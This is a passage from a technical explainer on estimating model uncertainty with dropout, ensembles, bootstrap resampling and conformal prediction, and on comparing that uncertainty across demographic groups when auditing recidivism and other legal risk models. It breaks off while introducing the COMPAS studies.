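| 50%, 65%, 80% | 65% | 0.2125 | 0.0150 | 0.2275 |
| 5%, 95%, 95% | 65% | 0.0475 | 0.1800 | 0.2275 |

Some researchers use entropy instead of variance. They subtract the average entropy of the members' predictions from the entropy of their average prediction, and call the difference mutual information. For Daniel it is 0.934 − 0.885 = 0.049 bits.

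The arithmetic is the same however the auditor obtains the different versions of the model, but the meaning of the epistemic part of the uncertainty depends on what makes the versions differ.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off some of a neural network's units so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Developers normally disable it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on. The auditor runs the same case through the network perhaps 50 times, each time with different units switched off, and measures how much the predictions vary.

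In BayesJudge, Azam and colleagues built on this method by adding prior assumptions about the network's weights and kernel functions, which transform the inputs so that the model can capture more complicated relationships.

Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Making 50 runs takes about 50 times as much computation as one prediction, which is usually far less than training another network. The method is of little use for the simple statistical formulas behind most risk scores, because they have no hidden units to switch off.

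*Enhancing Monte Carlo Dropout Performance for Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) states that the results of Monte Carlo dropout depend heavily on the share of units switched off and are less well calibrated than those of ensembles. Switching off a higher share makes the versions of the model differ more, so the auditor's choice of share partly determines how uncertain the model appears.

Monte Carlo dropout can also fail to show where data is lacking. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) trained small networks on 15, 50 or 150 points from a known curve, leaving a gap in the middle. Two Bayesian methods gave higher uncertainty in the gap, as they should, but the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout stayed about the same everywhere.

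If this also happens in legal models, predictions for a group with almost no training cases could appear as certain as those for any other group. The experiments used only one or two numerical inputs, so they are only indirect evidence about models that read case files, and Djupskås and colleagues call for more tests before anyone rejects the method. They found that combining networks trained from different random starting points made the uncertainty rise in the gap, but this partial remedy required training several networks, which lost much of the method's computational savings.

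### Bayesian networks and ensembles

An ordinary neural network learns a single value for each of its weights during training. A Bayesian neural network instead learns a range of plausible values for each weight, described by a mean and a standard deviation. Drawing one value from every range produces a complete version of the network, and the auditor can repeat this to get as many versions as they want. Kuzucu and colleagues used this method for their fairness measures.

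A developer has to choose a Bayesian network before training. The exact Bayesian calculation takes too much computation for large networks, so developers use approximations, and the choice of approximation can greatly affect the uncertainty estimates. In the label-noise experiments of *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), switching between Bayesian methods changed the estimates much more than switching between two sets of images.

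A deep ensemble is simpler. The developer trains the same network several times on the same data, each time with different random starting weights and a different order of cases. Training ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as training one. In *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, Jain and Bates (2025) used ten networks for most of their tasks but only four for a collection of 1.28 million images, because of limited computing power.

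Members of a deep ensemble differ only because of randomness in training, which makes the method unsuitable for a logistic regression tool such as RisCanvi. Logistic regression normally has a single best solution for a given dataset, so retraining on the same records produces the same formula. The estimated epistemic uncertainty would then be zero, even for a group with ten cases.

### Retraining on resampled data

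An auditor can measure how much predictions depend on who happened to be in the training data by training models on different versions of that data, usually with the bootstrap. From a training set of 5,000 people, the auditor draws 5,000 at random, putting each person back after the draw, so some people appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. The auditor trains a model on this new set, repeats the process many times and compares the models' predictions for the same people, none of whom were in the original training set.

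In *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained 100 logistic regression models on COMPAS data in this way. All 100 predicted that one person would reoffend, but they split about evenly on another, so that person's prediction depended on which model a court used.

Cooper and colleagues measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two of the models, picked at random, agree about a person. If B₁ of B models predict rearrest and B₀ predict no rearrest, the formula is:

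Self-consistency = 1 − 2B₀B₁ / (B(B − 1))

Self-consistency is 1 minus the share of pairs of models that disagree. Cooper and colleagues usually use 101 models. If 81 predict that Daniel will be rearrested and 20 predict that he won't, his self-consistency is 1 − (2 × 20 × 81) / (101 × 100) ≈ 0.68. Full agreement gives 1, and a split of 51 to 50 gives about 0.495, the lowest possible value. At least 87 of the 101 models have to agree to reach 0.75, an illustrative threshold in their paper.

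Self-consistency also depends on the cut-off for high risk. Suppose the models' probabilities for Daniel follow a bell curve around 65%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With a cut-off of 50%, practically every model labels him high risk, so his self-consistency is about 1. With a cut-off of 70%, about 16 of the 101 models label him high risk, and his self-consistency falls to 0.73. The spread of the probabilities is the same in both cases. A group can therefore have low self-consistency simply because many of its members have probabilities near the cut-off.

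**Models can agree perfectly and all be wrong.** Cooper and colleagues acknowledge this. It can happen because the self-consistency formula doesn't include outcomes. In the earlier example, label bias raised group B's recorded reoffending rate from 40% to 60%. Almost every resampled set of 1,000 cases would give a rate close to 60%, so the model would predict reoffending for everyone in the group each time. Self-consistency would be 1, but the prediction would be wrong for 60% of the group.

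The amount of computing needed depends on the model. Cooper and colleagues trained several million models in about ten hours of computing, mostly on small tables of data. Retraining a large language model even 101 times would take far more.

Auditors can also compare models that are about equally accurate but use different formulas. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) calculates the lowest and highest risk that any nearly optimal model assigns to a person. The two differed for every person in its datasets, one of which concerned arrests. The gap was at least 20% for 35.3% of the breast cancer risk estimates. The results varied considerably with the accuracy measure used to define "nearly optimal".

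Singh and Castillo extended self-consistency to sets of equally good models and worked out the lowest mathematically possible average agreement. In their experiments on RisCanvi data, agreement could be substantially higher than this minimum. The existence of many equally good models does not by itself make a person's prediction arbitrary.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a list of answers that the model cannot rule out. The auditor needs the model's probabilities and a calibration set, which consists of cases with known outcomes that the developer did not use for training. The steps are:

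1. Choose how often the list should contain the recorded outcome, for example 90% of the time.
2. For each calibration case, subtract the probability that the model gave to the recorded outcome from 1. The result is high when the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort these error scores from lowest to highest. With n cases and a target of 1 − α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 cases and a 90% target, it is the 90th score.
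4. For a new person, list every answer whose error score would be at or below the threshold.

The number of answers in the list is a measure of uncertainty. If the threshold is 0.62, the list includes every answer with a probability of at least 38%. Daniel's list contains only "rearrest", because "no rearrest" has a probability of 35%. If the model had made larger errors on the calibration cases and the threshold were 0.70, his list would contain both answers.

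Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Procedure* that the method applies to any black-box model, one whose workings the auditor cannot see. But the method assumes that the calibration cases come from the same population as the new ones.

Berk and colleagues applied conformal prediction to a random sample of 300,000 people at arraignment, the hearing at which a US court reads out the charges. Their model predicted whether defendants would be arrested for a violent crime within 21 months of release. It forecast such an arrest for 28% of white defendants, but only 7.5% had one. The model over-forecast because the researchers weighted a missed violent arrest eight times as heavily as a false alarm. With a 95% target, the set of possible outcomes contained only "arrest" for 3% of white defendants, only "no arrest" for 58% and both for 39%, so for most of the forecasts of violence the method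 could not rule out "no arrest". *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (Kuchibhotla and Berk, 2021) likewise found that conformal sets and conventional error tables can give dramatically different pictures of uncertainty.

The 90% guarantee is an average over everyone, so it would still hold if the lists contained the recorded outcome for 92% of a group that makes up nine tenths of the population and for only 72% of the remaining tenth. An auditor can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each group, but small groups then have small calibration sets, which make their thresholds less stable.

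Separate thresholds may also leave one group with longer, less useful lists. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, gave such lists to people making decisions. Lists with equal coverage, which contained the right answer equally often for each group, led to more unequal results than lists based on one common threshold. Cresswell and colleagues suggest equalising the lists' average length across groups instead. For an auditor looking for uncertainty, length is the relevant measure because separate thresholds equalise coverage by design.

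Conformal prediction does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Its guarantee applies to recorded outcomes, so if police wrongly record some people as reoffenders, the prediction sets will cover the wrong records as reliably as the right ones. For bail, the calibration set can include only people whom judges released, so the guarantee may not hold for those they detained.

### What the epistemic estimate leaves out

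Besides leaving out systematic error, common estimates of epistemic uncertainty capture only part of the variation between possible models, as Jiménez and colleagues argue.

The argument about systematic error starts from a standard result. For a prediction p̂ of an outcome whose true probability is p, the expected squared error is:

p(1 − p) + (p − p̂)²

The first term is real aleatoric uncertainty, and the second is the model's own mistake. A model that learns its uncertainty from the size of its errors cannot separate the two, so it counts both as noise in the data.

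In a hypothetical group, the youngest quarter and the oldest quarter have a 60% risk of reoffending, and everyone in between has a 20% risk. The model has each person's age but can only raise or lower risk steadily with age, so its best fit is to predict 40% for everyone. The true aleatoric uncertainty averages 0.20, but the model's prediction implies 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24. The extra 0.04 is the square of the model's 20-percentage-point error. With thousands of cases, every retrained model would also predict about 40%, so the epistemic estimate would be close to zero. An auditor would conclude that nothing could reduce the uncertainty, even though a more flexible model trained on the same data would reduce it.

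Jiménez and colleagues found this pattern in an experiment with artificial data. Part of the data followed a complicated curve with almost no noise. A deep ensemble failed to learn the curve there, overestimated the aleatoric uncertainty and gave a low estimate of the epistemic uncertainty.

Jiménez and colleagues also argue that deep ensembles, which keep the training data fixed, capture only the variation in predictions that comes from chance in training. Predictions can also vary because the training sample was different. To measure both sources of variation, the team divided 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 datasets and trained five networks on each, from different random starting points, to predict trip duration.

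The average variance across these 500 networks was 0.0129. A deep ensemble gave an estimate of 0.0083, a bootstrap ensemble 0.0082 and Monte Carlo dropout 0.0106. Variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, two ways of approximating a Bayesian network, gave 0.0055 and 0.1148. The highest estimate was about 20 times the lowest on the same prediction task.

Jain and Bates take a more favourable view of deep ensembles. In their four tasks, which involved images and news articles, resampling the data added only 0.21 to 0.55 times as much uncertainty as randomness in training did. They conclude that ensembles work well because they capture the larger share of the uncertainty. Both papers agree that deep ensembles leave out the uncertainty from sampling the data, but they differ on how much this matters. It matters a lot for an audit, because having few cases from a group mainly affects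 that uncertainty.

High epistemic uncertainty for a group may come from unstable training rather than too little data, in which case averaging more networks could help more than collecting more cases. The estimate may also be low even when the model does not suit the group. To separate the effects of sampling and training, an auditor can resample the data with the random starting point fixed, then vary the starting point with the data fixed.

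Jiménez and colleagues recommend using several methods, checking for systematic error on separate test cases, and treating estimates of epistemic uncertainty as lower bounds. The last recommendation suits deep ensembles better than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, whose estimate for the taxi trips was about nine times the variance the researchers measured.

### The scale effect

The spread of a model's predictions also depends on how close they are to 50%. Logistic regression uses this formula to turn its weighted sum of inputs, the score z, into a probability:

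p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The slope of this curve is p(1 − p). It is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%. A small change in the score therefore has its largest effect on people near the middle:

spread of the probability ≈ p(1 − p) × spread of the score

Suppose retraining changes the scores in two groups by the same standard deviation, 0.2. For a group with risks near 50%, the probabilities vary by 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. For a group with risks near 20%, they vary by 0.16 × 0.2 = 0.032, or 3.2 points. Squaring these figures gives epistemic variances of 0.0025 and 0.0010. The group near 50% appears to have more than twice as much epistemic uncertainty, although its scores are just as stable.

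This effect is separate from the higher aleatoric uncertainty of predictions near 50%. Both make the model look less certain about groups whose predictions are closer to 50%, even if the training data is as informative about them as about other groups.

Using mutual information instead of the variance reduces the effect. Jain and Bates show that, with two outcomes and plenty of data, mutual information is roughly the variance of the predicted probability divided by 2p(1 − p). In the example, mutual information would be 36% lower for the group near 20%, whereas the variance is 59% lower.

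Measuring the spread of scores instead of probabilities does not settle the matter, because it can make the other group look less certain. Consider a model that simply copies each group's recorded rate, with 100 cases from each group:

| | Rate of 50% | Rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the probability | 5 points | 4 points |
| Standard error of the score | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Mutual information (in natural units) | 0.005 | 0.005 |

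The model is less certain about the group with the 50% rate when uncertainty is measured on probabilities, but less certain about the other group when it is measured on scores. Mutual information is the same for both groups, which matches their equal number of cases. An auditor who suspects a shortage of data should check whether the gap between groups remains when uncertainty is measured on a different scale.

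### Choosing a method for an audit

The method often depends on the auditor's access to the model. If a vendor supplies only predictions, the auditor can still use the probabilities reported with them. These come from the model the court uses, so the auditor does not need to establish that a retrained version behaves the same way. For a commercial chatbot, an auditor may have to estimate uncertainty from repeated answers to the same question.

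An auditor who has predictions and a record of outcomes can also check calibration and produce conformal sets, neither of which requires retraining. This is the best option for a closed model when the outcomes are reliable. It can also help with a tool that gives points instead of probabilities. If 70 of 200 people from one group with a PSA score of 4 missed court, the estimated risk for that group and score is 35%, with a standard error of 3.4 percentage points.

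An auditor who has a copy of a trained neural network but cannot retrain it can use Monte Carlo dropout, even if the developer did not use dropout in training. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes how to add dropout after training and use a separate set of cases with known outcomes to choose the share of units to switch off. This makes the method practical for large models that read case texts. However, the auditor should not take similar uncertainty across groups as evidence that each group has enough data.

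If the developer has already built a Bayesian network or an ensemble, the auditor can split its uncertainty into two parts with little extra work. In tests by Djupskås and colleagues, the Bayesian network had the advantage of becoming less certain where data were missing.

Resampling is the best choice when the auditor has the training data and the instructions for training the model. It works for logistic regression, takes little compute for small models, and directly tests whether predictions for a group depend on a handful of cases. For neural networks, the auditor should also vary the random starting point.

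Some vendors provide neither their model nor their training method. An auditor with similar court records could train substitute models on resamples of those records, but self-consistency depends on the whole training process, including the data and the type of model. The substitutes' predictions could therefore be more or less stable than those of the vendor's model.

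## Comparing confidence between groups

The simplest way to compare groups is to average the uncertainty estimates for the people in each one. However, groups with the same average can still differ in other ways, and a large gap can arise by chance when a group is small. An auditor also needs to compare the spread of uncertainty within each group, check calibration for each group, and estimate how large a gap chance alone could produce.

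### Four measures on one example

Suppose a model predicts a 10%, 20% or 40% risk of rearrest for each of 200 people, half from group A and half from group B.

| Predicted risk | Variance | Group A: people | Group A: rearrested | Group B: people | Group B: rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 10 | 1 | 40 | 8 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 80 | 16 | 20 | 6 |
| 40% | 0.24 | 10 | 4 | 40 | 20 |

The ratio of mean uncertainties divides one group's average by the other's. Group A's average variance is (10 × 0.09 + 80 × 0.16 + 10 × 0.24) / 100 = 0.161, and group B's is 0.164. The ratio of B to A is 1.02, so by this measure there is almost no gap.

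The share above a threshold is the fraction of people in a group whose predictive uncertainty exceeds a chosen value. With a threshold of 0.20, the share is 10% for group A and 40% for group B. With a threshold of 0.10, it is 90% for group A and 60% for group B, so the gap reverses. An auditor should therefore fix the threshold before looking at the results, preferably at the level where the court would stop relying on a prediction. Risk-coverage measures don't require a single threshold because they track a model's errors across all thresholds.

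A distance between distributions compares the groups at every level of uncertainty. If aₖ and bₖ are the shares of groups A and B at level k, one such distance is:

½ Σ |aₖ − bₖ|

In this example, the total variation distance is (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6, so 60% of group B would need a different prediction for the two groups to match. Another measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ bₖ log₂(bₖ / aₖ), which is 1.2 bits here. Both are zero when the distributions are identical, but neither shows which group the model is less certain about.

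Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed rates, weighted by the number of people at each level:

Σ (nₖ / n) |observed rateₖ − predicted rateₖ|

The calibration error is zero for group A. For group B it is 10 percentage points, because the observed rates of 20%, 30% and 50% are each 10 points above the prediction. If the model had predicted the observed rates, group B's average variance would have been 0.206 and the ratio 1.28, a difference that the model's overconfidence about group B had hidden.

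*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) notes that conformal prediction lists typically differ in average length between groups when the model is more accurate for one of them.

### Equal uncertainty as a definition of fairness

Kuzucu and colleagues define fairness as equal uncertainty for every group. They apply this definition separately to aleatoric, epistemic and total uncertainty, averaging each over the people in a group. In practice, they divide the minority group's average by the majority group's and accept any ratio from 0.8 to 1.2.

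The tolerance of one fifth comes from earlier work on unequal outcomes. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) gives the original "80% rule", under which one group's rate of positive predictions must be at least 80% of the other's. That rule concerns who receives a positive prediction, and a difference of one fifth may not matter equally for uncertainty.

Whether the ratio falls within the tolerance also depends on which group's average variance the auditor puts in the numerator. If the average variances are 0.16 and 0.20, dividing the first by the second gives 0.8, which passes, but dividing the second by the first gives 1.25, which fails.

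Ratios become unstable when uncertainty is close to zero. On Adult, a dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, Kuzucu and colleagues report an epistemic ratio of 151 between Black and white people. The variances were about 0.0001 and 0.0000006, so even for Black people the model's repeated predictions differed by only about one percentage point. An auditor should report the two averages next to their ratio. If the lower average is zero, the ratio is undefined. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) points out the same problem in other fairness measures for very small groups.

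A more basic objection is that a model can break the rule simply because the groups have different base rates. If the two groups' base rates are 20% and 40%, a model that reports exactly these rates has a variance ratio of 1.5 and counts as unfair, even though its probabilities are correct. Kuzucu and colleagues themselves warn that forcing a model's uncertainties to be similar may not change the real uncertainties, which come from the data.

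The definition is easy to confuse with "aleatoric discrimination" and "epistemic discrimination", two terms used in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023). The paper estimates the highest accuracy that any model could reach while meeting a chosen fairness rule. Aleatoric discrimination describes the limit that the data impose, and epistemic discrimination is how far an actual model falls short of it. Measuring either one doesn't require the model to report how uncertain it is.

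### Fair uncertainty does not imply fair predictions

Kuzucu and colleagues show with counterexamples that a model can be equally uncertain about two groups without performing equally well on them, and vice versa. They generated three artificial datasets, each with two groups and two possible outcomes, and trained a simple Bayesian network on each.

| How the groups differ | Accuracy | Aleatoric ratio | Epistemic ratio |
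|---|---|---|---|
| One group's cases lie close to the boundary between outcomes | 95% and 95% | 4.68 | 1.01 |
| One group's cases are much more spread out | 95% and 95% | 0.87 | 2.75 |
| One group's outcomes overlap more | 74% and 93% | 1.04 | 1.05 |

The epistemic ratio for the spread-out group is 2.75, as shown in the paper's table and confirmed by dividing the underlying values, 0.0011 and 0.0004. The paper's text mistakenly gives it as 275.

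The counterexamples prove the logical point, but they are less informative about noise in the data. In the dataset with the ratio of 4.68, the uncertain group's cases have coordinates between 0 and 1 for one outcome and between −1 and 0 for the other. These ranges do not overlap, so a perfect model would have no aleatoric uncertainty about this group. The trained model adds up weighted coordinates, so it gives cases near zero probabilities near 50%.

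Kuzucu and colleagues add the variances of both outcomes, so the highest possible value is 0.5. The uncertain group's value was 0.493, which means the model's average confidence in its predictions for that group can't have been above about 56%. Those predictions were right 95% of the time, so the model was badly underconfident, and a calibration check would have shown this.

The model's accuracy was 74% in one group and 93% in the other, but its average confidence was at most about 80% in either, so it was underconfident about the group it predicted better. If a model is calibrated within each group, its average confidence in each group equals its accuracy there, so two groups with equal average confidence must have equal accuracy.

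Even when a calibrated model is equally confident about two groups, it can make very different kinds of error in each. Suppose it gives everyone in one group a 30% risk of reoffending and everyone in the other a 70% risk. Its confidence is the same for both, but with a 50% cut-off it wrongly labels every non-reoffender in the second group high risk and none in the first.

Kuzucu and colleagues also tested real data, and on COMPAS they found higher uncertainty for Black defendants than for white defendants. They then used D-Vlog, a collection of 961 video blogs for detecting depression. A model that used both video and audio was right about 59% of women and 73% of men, but the ratios of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty between the two groups were both 1.00.

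The check worked better for a model that used sound alone. Its aleatoric ratio was 1.32, meaning it was more uncertain about women, and Kuzucu and colleagues identified the likely cause. The dataset's creators had cut every video at 596 seconds, but the videos of depressed women had averaged 667 seconds, so the model lost more information about women. Here the confidence gap pointed to a real fault in the data, which adding more videos cut the same way would not have fixed.

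### When a measure of uncertainty uses the labels

Urbinati, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Are you sure?*, applied the idea to content moderation. They tested 11 language models that detect hate speech on two collections of messages, SBIC and CREHate, which record the gender and ethnicity of the people who labelled the messages. They compared four groups of these annotators: white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women.

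F1 scores and uncertainty showed different patterns across groups. In 15 of 22 comparisons, the models predicted women's labels better than men's, as measured by F1. On the uncertainty measure, however, most models had the lowest values for white men in SBIC and non-white men in CREHate. Urbinati and colleagues conclude that uncertainty reveals bias against non-white people that F1 scores do not show.

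The measure makes this conclusion doubtful. It is based on the Brier score, which partly measures accuracy because it compares a model's probabilities with a label. For each message, Urbinati and colleagues calculate the score against one annotator's label and subtract the score against the majority's label.

Suppose a model gives "hateful" a probability of 80% and the majority label is also "hateful". If an annotator chose "not hateful", the difference between the model's score against the annotator's label and its score against the majority label is 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.60. If the annotator chose "hateful", the difference is zero, whether the model's probability was 51% or 99%. In SBIC, the difference is therefore zero for the 95.1% of individual labels that match the majority.

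To compare groups, Urbinati and colleagues then sort the differences into negative, zero and positive, and calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each group's distribution and that of all annotators. With two possible labels, the sorting discards the size of the probability and keeps only how often a group's annotators disagreed with the majority and which label the model gave the higher probability. A group that supplied most of the labels will also have a distribution close to the overall one, whatever the model predicts.

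The finding that uncertainty and performance are unrelated is also weak. Urbinati and colleagues base it on t-tests with p-values of 0.14 and 0.11, but a t-test compares averages and does not measure correlation. With only 11 models, even a correlation of 0.5 would not be statistically significant.

The groups in this study are people who labelled messages, whereas an auditor of a legal model compares groups of people the predictions are about.

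### How large a gap chance can produce

Suppose a model is highly uncertain about 29% of group A and 20% of group B. If these shares come from separate people, the standard error of the gap is:

√(p_A(1 − p_A)/n_A + p_B(1 − p_B)/n_B)

With 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, the standard error of the gap is √(0.29 × 0.71/600 + 0.20 × 0.80/400) = 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, from about 4 to 14 points. If the true shares were equal, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 1,000 audits.

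With only 40 people in group B, the standard error rises to 6.6 points. The interval runs from about −4 to 22 points, and chance would produce a gap this large in about 17 of 100 audits. The 9-point gap, which was good evidence in the larger sample, is therefore weak evidence here.

Adding more people to group A would hardly help. Even with unlimited data on group A, the standard error would still be 6.3 points because group B has only 40 people. If the percentages stayed the same, group B would need roughly 90 people for the interval to exclude zero.

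An interval that includes zero does not show that the model treats the groups alike, since the true gap could still be 20 points. With very large samples, such as groups of 60,000 and 40,000 people, a one-point gap would be statistically significant, but the auditor would still have to judge whether it matters.

This calculation treats the model as fixed. *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025) points out that such intervals leave out the variation that comes from the model's training data. If the court plans to retrain the model every year, the auditor should also calculate the gap for several versions of the model trained on resampled data. The formula also underestimates the error if the same person appears in the data several times, as repeat defendants often do.

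### Calibration error in small groups

Small samples make estimates of the gap in average uncertainty less precise, but they bias measured calibration error upwards. An observed rate can be above or below the true rate by chance. Calibration error is calculated from the size of each difference, regardless of direction, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling out.

If a model is perfectly calibrated and an observed rate has a standard error of σ, the expected absolute difference between the observed and predicted rates is σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. In the example of 200 people, a perfectly calibrated model would show an average error of about 5 points in each group. Group B's error of 10 points is about twice that. If group B had 25 people instead of 100, chance alone would produce an error of about 11 points, so 10 points would be unremarkable.

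In *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis*, Ricci Lara, Mosquera and colleagues (2023) found this effect in a model that detects skin cancer. Their dataset had about 20 times as many images of light skin as of dark skin, and the model appeared less well calibrated for dark skin on common measures. When they cut the larger group to the size of the smaller one, the difference disappeared. Because smaller samples can also hide a real difference, they repeated the test on artificial data with known calibration and confirmed that the measures themselves depended on sample size.

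Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, measured the effect with data on deaths after heart attacks. The same model had an average calibration error of 13.0 per thousand on 500 patients and 4.4 per thousand on 32,000. A perfectly calibrated model would have had an error of 12.0 per thousand on 500 patients.

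Their most effective correction looks for a smaller true error that would, on average, produce the observed error once chance variation is added. It reduced the estimate for 500 patients to 6.7 and barely changed the estimate for 32,000. An auditor who compares calibration across groups should use a correction like this or compare samples of equal size, because otherwise the smallest group will tend to look worst.

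### Comparing like with like

Confidence, entropy and variance depend only on the predicted probability, so two people with a predicted risk of 30% have the same value on all three. An auditor therefore can't use these measures to separate a fault in the data from a difference in risk by comparing only people with the same predicted probability.

Matching people by score is useful for comparing measures that can differ at the same predicted probability, such as epistemic uncertainty and calibration. For epistemic uncertainty, matching also removes the scale effect that makes predictions near 50% look less stable. For calibration, if people with a 30% score reoffend 30% of the time in one group and 45% in the other, the groups differ in a way that would not be visible in average confidence.

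To adjust confidence for base rates, an auditor can divide a group's average predictive variance by the variance implied by its base rate. This gives the share of uncertainty that remains after the model has used the facts of each case. For example, if two groups have base rates of 20% and 40%, the implied variances are 0.16 and 0.24. If the model's average variances are 0.12 and 0.18, the second group's is 1.5 times the first's, but 75% of the uncertainty remains in both, so the facts are equally informative about each group.

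*Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2026) similarly warns that gaps in positive prediction rates between age groups in chest X-ray data may reflect how common disease is at each age.

The adjustment can hide label bias because it relies on recorded outcomes. If biased policing has raised a group's rearrest rate, dividing by the variance of that rate can remove the gap the auditor is looking for. The raw and adjusted figures should therefore appear together.

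Auditors can also match people on facts such as the charge and earlier convictions. Matching on every input the model uses would hide any problem with the data, because the model gives people with identical inputs the same probability, so the gap would always be zero.

### Intersecting groups and repeated tests

Comparing confidence by gender and by race separately can miss a gap that affects people with a particular combination of the two. Suppose a model is highly uncertain about 10% of white men, 30% of white women, 30% of Black men and 10% of Black women, with 100 people in each group. The share is then 20% for men, women, Black people and white people alike.

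Splitting people into more groups quickly leaves few in each. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) split the 4,591 respondents in a US survey into 12 groups by race and education. Among the 30% of respondents set aside for calibration, the largest group had 355 people on average and the smallest had 32.

Comparing more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. Twelve groups form 66 pairs. If an auditor tests every pair at the 5% level and no real differences exist, about three pairs will appear to differ by chance. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests. With 66 tests, the threshold is about 0.08%, and the 9-point gap with 600 and 400 people would narrowly miss significance. If the auditor had planned only 12 tests, one for each group against everyone else, the threshold would be 0.42% and the gap would be significant.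 An auditor should decide which comparisons to make before seeing the results and report all of them.

Dividing the 5% in this way is often stricter than necessary, because tests that include the same people have correlated results. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) instead uses the bootstrap to calculate limits that hold for many groups at once. The method can flag groups for which a model performs badly and certify those for which it performs adequately, for example by false positive rate in recidivism prediction. Certification is useful because it requires evidence that a gap is small, which a group of 40 people usually can't provide.

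An auditor may not know in advance which groups to examine. *On the Role of Calibration in Benchmarking Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a test that searches all subgroups in a dataset for poor calibration in a single pass. According to the paper, earlier methods checked only a predefined list of groups and needed large samples to give any guarantee.

### Uncertain group labels

These comparisons all assume that the auditor knows who belongs to which group. Court judgments often do not state this directly. In *FairLex*, Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) created group labels for about 11,000 European Court of Human Rights cases. They inferred an applicant's gender from pronouns and words such as "Mr" or "husband", and calculated age from the year of birth given in the facts.

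Of the 9,000 training cases, this method identified 4,407 with male applicants and 1,287 with female applicants. The other 3,306 had no gender label, often because the text gave no clue or the case had several applicants. There were more than twice as many unlabelled cases as cases identified as having female applicants. Chalkidis and colleagues kept the unlabelled cases in the training data but left them out of the scores they reported for each group. They acknowledge that their method cannot identify non-binary applicants.

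Leaving out cases with no gender label can distort a comparison of confidence. A short statement of facts may contain no pronouns to indicate gender and may also give the model little information. If such cases are more common among women, leaving them out will make the model look more certain about women than it is. An auditor should at least report the average uncertainty of the unlabelled cases, which requires no group label.

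Wrong group labels can make the gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a model is highly uncertain about 29% of group A and 20% of group B, but 15% of the people labelled as each group belong to the other. If the mislabelled people are typical of their true groups, the measured shares become 27.7% and 21.4%. The gap shrinks from 9 points to 6.3, and the auditor needs about twice as many people to detect it.

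Inferred labels may also systematically undercount some groups and overcount others. *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024) compared the race scores in a voter file with the race that North Carolina voters had reported. The scores generally underestimated the number of African American voters and overestimated the number of white voters. If the people such scores mislabel differ from the rest of their group, for example because they live in different neighbourhoods, the measured gap in confidence may be too large, too small or in the wrong direction. Before comparing the groups, the auditor could estimate these errors by asking a sample of people how they identify.

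## Recidivism scores: what four studies of the same data found

Between 2023 and 2026, four research teams used records from one Florida county to study whether models that predict reoffending, or recidivism, are more certain about people of some races than others. Two teams found that their models were less certain about Black defendants than about white defendants, though by very different amounts. A third found no difference between white and non-white defendants. The fourth found that racial gaps in error rates were largest among the most confident predictions. The teams used different models and measured different things, and none tested whether the recorded outcomes were biased.

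### The COMPAS data and the dispute over the score

The data come from Broward County, where most people booked into jail answered a COMPAS questionnaire and received risk scores from 1 to 10. In 2016 ProPublica obtained two years of these scores and matched them with criminal records. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, ProPublica counted a new arrest within two years as recidivism and any score above 4 as higher risk. COMPAS's false positive rates were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants, and its false negative rates were 28% and 48%, respectively. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, disputed the analysis. According to *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), the company and outside observers pointed out that the scores were calibrated across races.

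The data supported both sides, because a score generally cannot meet both standards when base rates differ between groups. Calibration was also imperfect. Among people COMPAS rated as higher risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) finds that this difference is statistically significant.

The records also contain ordinary mistakes. ProPublica matched people by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, reports an important error in how ProPublica built the two-year recidivism files that many researchers use.

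**All four studies trained new models instead of auditing COMPAS, the commercial score.** These models used facts such as age, charge and earlier offences to predict rearrest. Findings about them do not carry over to COMPAS. For example, ProPublica's counts imply that COMPAS was correct for 64% of Black defendants and 67% of white defendants. A network that Kuzucu and colleagues trained on the same county's records was correct for 70% of Black defendants and 68% of white defendants, which reverses the order.

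### Two studies that found more uncertainty about Black defendants

Kuzucu and colleagues trained a Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer of 100 units on data about 6,172 defendants. They drew ten versions of the network for each prediction and split the variance into epistemic and aleatoric parts. The ratios below divide the first group's average by the second's.

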